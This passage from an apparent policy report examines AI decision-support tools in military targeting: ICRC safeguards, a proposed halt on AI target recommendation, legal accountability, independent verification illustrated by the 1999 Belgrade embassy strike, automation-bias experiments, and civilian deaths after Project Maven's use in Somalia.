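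| Discuss the tools only as part of military AI in general | Governments stay flexible | The results would probably be too general to contain detailed safeguards |

Blanchard and Bruun think that any of these could be justified and that the choice will depend on what governments are willing to do. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

The November conference has made joint talks look less attractive. The expert group has two years to finish an instrument its members already disagree on, and analysts' tools would add a much larger subject. A separate process for analysts' tools would avoid that problem, but it would have to decide how to treat a database that sends its list straight to a drone. Both sets of rules might apply to it, or each forum might leave it to the other.

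### Conditions for using the tools, and a proposal to halt them

The ICRC thinks that careful use of decision-support tools could reduce civilian harm, for instance if software alerts forces to civilians nearby or helps them choose a less destructive weapon, so it does not want to ban them. But it wants people to make the legal decisions, and its submission has 16 recommendations for ensuring that they do.

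Several concern the design of the software. Users should be able to see how a tool used its data to produce its output and how current the data are, and to challenge the result. In the furniture workshop case, the analyst's screen would have to show that the delivery note was seven months old. The data and tests should include realistic civilian life, so that a model learns to recognize ordinary deliveries as well as rocket deliveries.

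The ICRC also recommends that, before deciding how to use a tool, the army ask whether it suits the task. The army should restrict each tool to tasks and settings for which it has been specifically tested. Users must compare the output with all other information reasonably available, and never rely on it alone. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. If a review after a strike finds a problem, the army should be able to suspend the tool until it has been fixed and retested. The ICRC rules out some uses, including nuclear command and control and supplying targets to weapons that attack people autonomously.

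The ICRC's conditions would reduce the speed that attracts armies to these tools. An army could also follow many of the conditions in form only, for example by giving officers a way to open the sources but no time to use it.

Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, wants to go further. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until there are international rules. The group wants those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause, and it would have to be possible to trace how the systems contributed to that harm. People would have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and companies would have to protect that right.

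Its main argument is that the promised benefits for civilians are hypothetical, while the pattern so far has been more attacks with very little human evaluation. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who defends the tools only by describing what they could do. A halt would apply only to recommending targets, so armies could still use AI to find civilians.

Governments would have to decide whether the proposed halt covers ranked lists, which don't explicitly recommend anyone, and an army that wanted to keep its software could rename its recommendations "alerts". The proposed right to withhold data would be even harder to apply in a war, because armies take phones from prisoners and intercept calls without asking, and fighters would be the first to use the right. It might work better against companies that sell location data, because courts can give them orders in peacetime.

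### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a model gives the delivery driver a score of 0.87, an analyst labels him a member of the armed group, and an officer approves a strike under rules set by a senior commander. The strike kills him, and soldiers then find his delivery receipts. Any responsibility for his death lies with people, not the software. The ICRC stresses that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement.

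The state is responsible under international law if its forces broke the rules, and may owe compensation. A mistake is a violation only if those involved failed to do what was feasible to verify the target, given what they knew or could have found out. If evidence of the mistake was already in a database that the analyst could have searched in a minute, the state has a weak defence.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires more than a mistake. An officer who read the file and honestly believed that the driver was a fighter would normally not be guilty. The case is less clear for an officer who knew that a third of the names on the list were wrong and approved them all without reading the files. International courts have disagreed on whether such recklessness is enough.

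The senior commander may have set the threshold and the time allowed for each case. Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent. But this requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so if the officer made an honest mistake, prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own orders instead.

An analyst who wrote a wrong label in good faith might face retraining or discipline, but probably not a criminal trial. A trial would be more likely if the analyst had hidden the evidence for the label or invented a source.

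The company that made the model is usually the least likely to be penalized. In the United States, a military supplier can often defeat a claim over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. That gives suppliers a reason to disclose error rates. They may be able to do little else after delivery, because the June 2026 memorandum, according to Mondaq, calls for contracts under which no company can disable or materially modify a national security AI system. A supplier that discovered a fault could warn the Pentagon, but officials would decide whether to switch off the model.

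Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to finding out who was at fault. One is that people cannot explain why a "black box" system produced a particular output. The other is the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to a result that none of them seems responsible for it. Lawyers first raised both about autonomous weapons, but analysts' tools may make the "many hands" problem worse because they affect more stages of the targeting cycle. In the driver's case, the officer can say that he trusted the analyst, who trusted the model, whose makers had warned that someone should check its scores.

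Blanchard and Bruun consider clear chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating harmful incidents useful for both kinds of system. In the driver's case, a useful audit trail would include his score, the threshold that day, who set it, and which documents the analyst and the officer opened before the strike. If the officer claims to have studied the file but, according to the log, it was open for only four seconds, investigators can ask about the discrepancy.

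## What an independent check by an analyst is supposed to add

How much protection a check gives depends on what the checker knows that the model and the first analyst didn't. Suppose the model gave the delivery driver a high score because he often visits the furniture workshop, and his file is mostly a list of those visits. An officer could read the whole file and only become more convinced that the score is right. An audit trail can show that the officer had the file open for an hour, but not whether anything in it could have exposed a mistake.

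### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilians or civilian objects. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes this rule as binding custom.

The duty covers more than looking at a file before approving it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that an army must gather and assess information, pass it on quickly, and use the most effective means reasonably available. The law does not demand certainty, but a commander may attack only once convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. If time passes between the decision and the attack, someone has to update the information.

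When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC notes that states still disagree about what this means in practice, and that a target's importance and urgency can affect what counts as feasible. Quéguiner adds that no army is obliged to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. The same thin file on the workshop might therefore satisfy the duty for a force with no aircraft, but not for one with an idle drone nearby. According to Just Security, the duty requires at least reasonably current data.

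Article 50 of the protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for homes, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. Until a revision in July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that any such presumption existed. It now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may attack with "some doubt" if they act in good faith and have taken feasible precautions.

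That seems to conflict with the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, quoted in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025). Under the commentary, commanders must call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt", and someone must seriously check its accuracy. The two can be reconciled, because slight doubt obliges a commander to look further. The harder question is what to do if some doubt remains after that.

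Michael Schmitt, a law professor, argues in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that an attack on a suspected target is unlawful if a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would hold back. He rejects a single level of certainty for all attacks. In his view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the suspected target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians.

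Schmitt's test is realistic, but it allows the most doubt when the army most wants to attack. In Iraq in 2003, US forces reportedly attacked buildings because they were fairly sure that a senior leader was inside. They relied partly on intercepted satellite phones, which the leaders might have given to someone else. Quéguiner thinks that attackers must know a particular individual's name and function for certain, however valuable the target. Schmitt's test could permit some of those attacks, but the attacker would still have to take any feasible steps that could resolve the doubt.

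The words analysts use to express doubt can mislead a commander. Voss points out that in the US intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, "likely" can mean a 55 per cent chance. If analysts nominated 1,000 people who each had that chance of being a fighter, about 450 would not be fighters.

### Vetting and validation

US doctrine divides verification into several steps. During target development, analysts study an enemy system such as the armed group's rocket supply, then its parts, and then individual buildings. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, they do this to work out what kind of action against each would achieve the commander's objectives. Subordinate commands then nominate targets to the joint commander.

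Intelligence staff then vet the file, assessing whether it is accurate about what the candidate target is, where it is and what it does. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that intelligence agencies take part in this review. The file must already include statements on possible harm to civilians and on what intelligence the army would gain or lose by striking. If either is missing, the agencies should not vet the file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have also set a timetable for "expedited" vetting.

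The commander or a delegate then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's objectives and the law, as the NATO board did with the workshop. They also check it against the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when the military may use force. Civil affairs staff advise on avoiding harm to civilians and protected sites.

Vetting is the only step that mainly checks whether the file is accurate. A lawyer who helps to validate the workshop as a target normally starts from the file, which says that it makes rockets. If it is really a carpenter's workshop, the army may still bomb it even if the legal advice is faultless. Just Security makes the same point about the Minab school, where a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have revealed the error.

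US doctrine is meant to prevent this. Just Security reads it as requiring officers to review every type of intelligence and keep target data current, so they may not simply accept a category that someone else entered in a database. US intelligence agencies also have written standards that require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate information from their own assumptions, and consider other explanations. But Congress has ordered the agencies to train staff in these standards every year, and Voss presumes it did so because analysts were not applying them well enough.

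### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its errors do not depend on the errors of the thing reviewed, because the checker uses other evidence or other reasoning. Suppose an analyst reads the files of 1,000 civilians and wrongly concludes that 100 of them are fighters. A second analyst, who is equally fallible, then checks those 100 files:

chance that both are wrong about a civilian = chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is wrong when the first is

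If the two make their mistakes independently, the second analyst misses one in ten of the 100 civilians, so ten remain on the list. If the second analyst makes the same mistakes as the first check, all 100 remain. The second analyst is equally accurate alone in both cases, so testing the two separately would not reveal the difference.

To make a check more independent, an army can change the person, the source or the line of reasoning:

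| What changes | In the driver's case | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A second analyst rereads the same file | Slips, such as a misread date, and conclusions that don't follow from the file | False statements in the file |
| The source | An analyst obtains the workshop's delivery schedule | False or outdated records, such as a phone linked to the wrong man | A mistaken assumption that analysts apply to both sources |
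| The reasoning | An analyst asks what an ordinary delivery driver's records would look like | Evidence that fits an innocent explanation just as well | False facts that both explanations take for granted |

A second person is the easiest of these to arrange. But if the second analyst had the same training and sees the first one's conclusion at the top of the page, their judgements may not differ much.

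A second source helps most when it fails in different circumstances from the first. Voss gives the example of a radar signal that leads an army to photograph the place it came from. Yugoslavia used decoys against NATO in 1999. A wooden model of a radar might pass for a real one in a photograph, but it wouldn't transmit anything, so the enemy would need a much better decoy to mislead an army that uses both a camera and a receiver.

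Separate sources can still miss the same thing. Before a 2019 air strike on Baghuz in Syria, a local partner force assured the Americans that there were no civilians in the area. US special forces on the ground reported that they could see none, and analysts could not make out any in drone video. The strike killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the count. The special forces and the analysts had established only that they could not see civilians, so both would have missed people who were out of sight.

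Changing how people reason takes few resources, but they find it hard. Voss describes confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea and avoid evidence against it. This bias was one of the reasons given for the 2021 US strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker whom analysts had mistaken for a member of the Islamic State. Collecting more information does not help much if people interpret all of it through the same idea. According to research Voss cites, being aware of such biases is not enough to overcome them, so an army may need to assign someone to argue for the innocent explanation.

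### Several reports from one source

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to support each other but all repeat one source. Suppose an informant tells the local police that the workshop makes rockets. The police tell an allied intelligence service, which includes the claim in its weekly summary. A police officer also mentions it to a journalist, who publishes it. The workshop's database entry now has a police report, an allied assessment and a news article in three layers, but they all come from one man, who may have a grudge against the carpenter.

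The odds used earlier for linking records also show how much difference this makes. Suppose the odds that the workshop makes rockets are one to 20 before any reports, and an informant's report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to four to 20, or a probability of 17 per cent. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 76 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the informant's one claim for three independent reports would therefore wrongly conclude that the workshop probably makes rockets.

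An analyst can test whether two reports are independent by asking whether the second would exist if the first source had kept quiet. To answer, the analyst has to trace each report to whoever first saw or heard something. That may be impossible, because intelligence services protect their informants' identities even from allies, so two services may rely on the same informant without ever finding out.

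Software can produce circular reporting too, as in the earlier example where one program's phrase "probable rocket production" raised the driver's score in another. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems contribute to one process, an error in one can spread through the whole process. Bloomberg News reports that the Pentagon's targeting manual, revised in April 2026, envisages AI that corroborates data by comparing it across multiple platforms. Such a program could find matching reports quickly, but it would also need data on where each report came from to determine whether they were independent.

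### What different checks remove from a list

Suppose analysts receive 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A good independent check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so 20 get through. It also mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones, or 45, which leaves 855. The final list has 875 nominations, of which 20, or 2.3 per cent, are wrong.

Now suppose that half of the 100 errors are also in the records the checker consults. For instance, the database may link a phone to the wrong man, and the checker looks up the phone in the same database. The checker misses all 50 of these errors. The checker catches 80 per cent of the other 50 and misses ten, so 60 wrong names remain among 915, or 6.6 per cent.

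The third checker only confirms that each person is male. +972 reported that Israeli officers made roughly this check on names from Lavender, and this report examines that account later. If all 900 fighters and 95 of the 100 wrongly listed people are men, the check removes five names. Of the 995 that remain, 9.5 per cent are wrong.

| Check | Wrong names left | Right names left | Share of the list that is wrong |
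|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Independent | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Half the errors are also in the checker's records | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Confirms only that the person is male | 95 | 900 | 9.5% |

An army could truthfully say that a person had checked every name on any of the last three lists.

Checking the records more carefully does little to catch errors in the records themselves. If the checker in the second case caught every error that could be found from the records, 50 wrong names would still get through, and 5.5 per cent of the list would be wrong. That is more than twice the share left by the independent checker, who catches only 80 per cent of the wrong names.

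Adding another reviewer who uses the same records doesn't help much either. If this reviewer also catches 80 per cent of the errors the records can reveal and rejects 5 per cent of the right names, the number of wrong names falls from 60 to 52, but the list loses another 43 right ones, so about 6 per cent of it is still wrong. A second reviewer with fresh evidence could do far better. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the second would reduce the 20 wrong names on the best list to four.

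Nobody knows in advance how many of the errors are also in the checker's records. An army could estimate this by investigating a random sample of approved names with sources that neither the analysts nor the checkers had used.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The strike that hit the Chinese embassy on 7 May 1999 and killed three journalists was meant for the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the headquarters was the only target the CIA selected in NATO's 78-day bombing campaign.

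Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, explained to a congressional committee how this happened. The CIA had the correct street address for the headquarters but needed coordinates, and none of the three maps that staff consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated its position with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location and is unsuitable for air strikes. The building the officer picked was the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

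After that, the target went through several checks:

- **Meetings at the CIA.** Three meetings reviewed the nomination, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location.
- **Review by the military.** Staff at US European Command and the Joint Staff received a file with no warning that the location was uncertain, so they assumed it was accurate.
- **Comparison of coordinates.** The reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with what an analyst at the US mapping agency had entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process" that could not uncover the original error.
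- **Search for protected buildings.** Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.
- **Satellite images.** The images showed no flags, seals or other signs of an embassy.

Many people reviewed the target, but almost none of them brought in new evidence about which building it was. The comparison of coordinates only tested whether two records agreed. The search for protected buildings did use other information, but checking several databases was no safer than checking one, because nobody had recorded the embassy's move in any of them.

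US officials had visited the Chinese embassy at its new site in Belgrade, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address. The address was a side detail, so nobody copied it into a database. Tenet argued that nobody assembling a file on an arms agency would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was, which is a fair defence of the officer who prepared the file. But a reviewer could have asked people who had served in Belgrade what stood at the target coordinates, even without suspecting an embassy.

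One intelligence officer did have independent evidence that the location was wrong. He was not working on the target and heard about the nomination by chance, but he remembered information from a few years earlier that put the headquarters a block away. On 4 May he phoned an officer at the task force in Naples. That evening he found more evidence of the error, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on.

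When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He phoned Naples again and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. He never suspected that it was an embassy, but his belief that it was probably the wrong building should have been enough for someone to postpone the strike.

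Tenet had an obvious interest in presenting the bombing as an accident, and China at first rejected the US explanation. But he admitted serious failures by his own agency in his testimony. The committee's staff also studied the original targeting documents and interviewed the people on both ends of the phone calls. The chairman said the calls appeared to be a simple miscommunication.

After the bombing, the US government told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. It also planned to ask other governments for the locations of their buildings in future conflicts. Asking China for its embassy's address would be an independent check, because the answer would not come from a US database.

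### What else a person can add

A person may know things that nobody thought to put in a database. Voss mentions public information that an aid group hands out food in a certain place on a certain day of the week. An analyst who follows local news would know to avoid that day, but someone who reads only the target's file could miss this. In the driver's case, someone familiar with the town might recognise the long boxes as shelving.

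Analysts can also notice recent changes. For example, a new family may have moved in above a workshop since it was last photographed, or the owner may have sold the workshop. An analyst with reason to suspect such a change doesn't need to prove it to be useful, because the suspicion justifies sending another drone to look.

An analyst can also help by recording doubt where the next reader will see it. Voss explains that analysts tend to either accept evidence of uncertain quality completely or reject it, because it is hard to reason with probabilities. A note such as "location estimated from maps, not confirmed" could have changed how the reviewers read the Belgrade file.

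Finally, an analyst can refuse to approve a nomination, but refusing protects people only if it stops the process. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had good evidence but no authority over the strike, and his concerns never reached senior managers who might have intervened.

A program could also provide an independent check. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a program might catch more errors than a tired analyst rereading the original database, because it would use a different source.

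### What the check costs

If an independent check takes three hours, checking 1,000 nominations takes 3,000 hours, or 30 days for ten analysts who each work ten hours a day. In the example above, this removes 80 wrongly listed people, at about 38 hours of work for each person removed. Confirming that someone is male might take a minute, or about 17 hours for the whole list, but it would remove only five of the wrongly listed people.

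The analyst making the independent check also rejects 45 people or places that really are military targets. If one is a workshop that makes rockets, the armed group can keep firing them, and people on the other side may die because of the delay. Analysts can nominate the workshop again when they have better evidence, but a mobile launcher may be gone by then.

Quéguiner accepts that staff need a faster procedure for fleeting targets, with criteria set in advance, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions. In the 2003 Iraq war, US estimates of likely harm to civilians reportedly worked rather well for planned strikes but not for targets that emerged during the fighting, when there was too little time to make the estimates precise.

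Gathering new evidence also requires drones, interpreters and analysts, and Voss notes that armies always want more intelligence than they can collect. So they rank their questions, and the commander's priorities rarely include civilian objects. An analyst who wants a drone to find out who lives above the workshop may have to wait behind units that want to find enemy missiles.

The number of people available for this work is partly a political choice. In early 2025, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, asked to keep all 16 members of its civilian protection staff. It warned that reducing the programme would increase the "risk of target misidentification", according to a memo quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme across the military to a handful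 of people, though ProPublica reports that the Pentagon may partly revive it. A commander who has lost these staff could argue that a check the staff used to make is no longer feasible. That might excuse the commander, but it is a much weaker excuse for the government that removed the staff.

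## How well people check what a machine suggests

A check protects nobody if the person making it always agrees with the software. Psychologists have studied two ways people misjudge a machine's advice. Automation bias is accepting the advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it even when it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias might lead an officer to approve a strike on the delivery driver without opening the driver's receipts, while algorithm aversion might lead an officer to ignore software that correctly warns of a family living above the workshop.

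### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to pretend to choose targets for a drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it was agreeing or disagreeing at random.

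| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, when the robot disagreed with participants, their final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. This was possible because each question had only two answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct answer. Participants' first answers were right 65 per cent of the time, so if they had switched to the robot's answer every time it disagreed, only 35 per cent of their final answers in those rounds would have been right.

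The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. Even when a plain machine showed its answers in a text box, as an analyst's software might, people changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

People deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure. Those who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so the robot's disagreement was less likely to move them toward an attack than away from one.

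Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and they stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It was also harder than an analyst's job in one respect, because the symbol had gone and participants had nothing to check. Nobody told them how often the robot was right. On average they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and changing an answer is reasonable for someone who believes that. The experiment shows what can happen when people have only a general impression of how good a machine is, but it doesn't prove that they are careless. An officer who receives a name and a score, with no access to the sources, has little more to go on than the participants did.

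### Who relies on the machine too much or too little

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

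Those who knew a little about AI relied on it most. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make officers more trusting before a longer one makes them less so, but the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of training.

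Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, either. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. For many of them, advice that was right half the time was about as good as their own judgement.

The best evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026). In May 2025 they repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

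| | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one that was still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

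Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this is doubtful. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and their totals seem to include rounds in which someone was already right and had nothing to change. About half of the 516 cadet rounds would have had right advice, so the 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. In most of those rounds, the cadet had probably already given the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

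The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 45 per cent of the cadets contacted took part. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The researchers suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but cannot prove it. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook something because the machine gave no warning, which matters a great deal when the machine should have warned about civilians.

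People may distrust a machine's moral advice and still accept its facts. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But one called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This is not very reassuring for the tools that analysts use, because in a strike on the driver, the software would contribute the statement that he is probably a fighter. That statement looks like a fact, and the moral judgement depends on it.

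### Two accidents and a targeter's account

People have died in war both because operators trusted a machine too much and because they rejected correct information from one. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with the Patriot missile system that killed three people in 2003. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and the established practice was to leave it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

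Evidence about today's targeting software is mostly anecdotal. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media about a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first. He changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen. He had little information about why the machine had flagged them.

This is one man's experience, and the clicks don't show that he approved any wrong targets. If nearly all the suggestions were good, a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons for the suggestions, because that left him no way to tell good ones from bad. His change of attitude also fits earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy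 varied. Users may therefore get worse at noticing the remaining mistakes as software improves.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with the experiments, in which people had the final say but often deferred to the machine. But it is the opinion of critics and doesn't show how often officers approve wrong targets. Finding that out would require comparing officers' decisions with what was really in the vans and buildings.

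### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to such a comparison counts civilian deaths rather than officers' mistakes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined US strikes in Somalia for Airwars, a non-profit group that records civilian harm. In December 2017, according to Manson, the military introduced software from Project Maven at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The software used computer vision to detect people and vehicles in drone video. The analysis compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The Intercept ran it under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

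| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many people on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because each strike killed more civilians on average.

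The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so if four more of the earlier strikes had harmed civilians, the share would be almost the same in both periods.

The counts are also uncertain. *Back Again: How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) explains that Airwars draws on news reports, US military statements, other monitoring groups, official answers to information requests and Somali Twitter. The US military's Africa Command had claimed only 245 of the 329 likely US strikes that the paper took from the Airwars data.

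Estimates of the dead differ even more. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while Africa Command acknowledged two. The minimum of 71 is lower than the new analysis's count of 104 deaths for just four of those years, so Airwars must have added or reassessed cases since. Some of the rise may reflect better records if more reporters and monitors were watching Somalia after 2017.

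The main rival explanation is that the rules changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive designating parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Before that, strikes required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, for most of the Obama presidency US forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they were a threat to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination beforehand between the military and intelligence agencies. In *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, Oladipo (2026) adds that the Pentagon moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

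These changes made more people eligible for attack and let officers be less certain about who else was nearby, so they could have produced the whole pattern without any AI. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began months before Maven arrived, and the "before" period in the analysis includes part of it.

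Later policy changes might help to separate the two causes. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War* describes how the Biden administration restored the near-certainty standard in 2022. But strikes to defend Somali forces did not need the president's advance approval, and officials described almost all US strikes in Somalia under Biden as defending those forces. After Trump returned to office, US forces carried out 144 strikes in a year, which Oladipo writes is more than half the total for his entire first term. This again suggests that policy strongly affects the number of strikes.

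Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and an army that finds more targets can kill more civilians even if it checks each target as carefully as before. The first models were also inaccurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that their detection accuracy there was below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

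Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. There is therefore no good evidence from Somalia that Maven increased harm either.

Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven's role is known, the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven's detection was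 still correct, because there was a vehicle. The commanders had to work out who was in it while the raid was under way and most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound.

### How many minutes each nomination gets

The time available for each check is simple to calculate:

minutes per nomination = reviewers × minutes each of them works ÷ nominations

Maven's capacity, in Manson's account, rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. For the number of reviewers, Kahn and colleagues offer a useful comparison. With Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people to perform about as well as the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had relied on more than 2,000. If everyone spends ten hours a day on reviews and nothing else, the times are:

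| Reviewers | 1,000 nominations a day | 5,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 200 | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 20 hours | 4 hours |

No real unit matches any row of the table exactly. The 20 people did other work besides reviewing, and the 5,000 is the capacity of the whole system, which many units share. But the table shows how the effects of having fewer people and more nominations multiply. Going from 2,000 people and 1,000 nominations to 20 people and 5,000 nominations cuts the time for each nomination by a factor of 500.

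Independently checking all 5,000 possible targets in one day, at three hours each, would take 1,500 analysts. Twenty analysts could check 66 a day. That might be enough if the army plans to attack only 50 of the 5,000, because it needs to check thoroughly only those it may strike. In the war against Iran, however, US forces reportedly attacked up to 1,000 targets a day.

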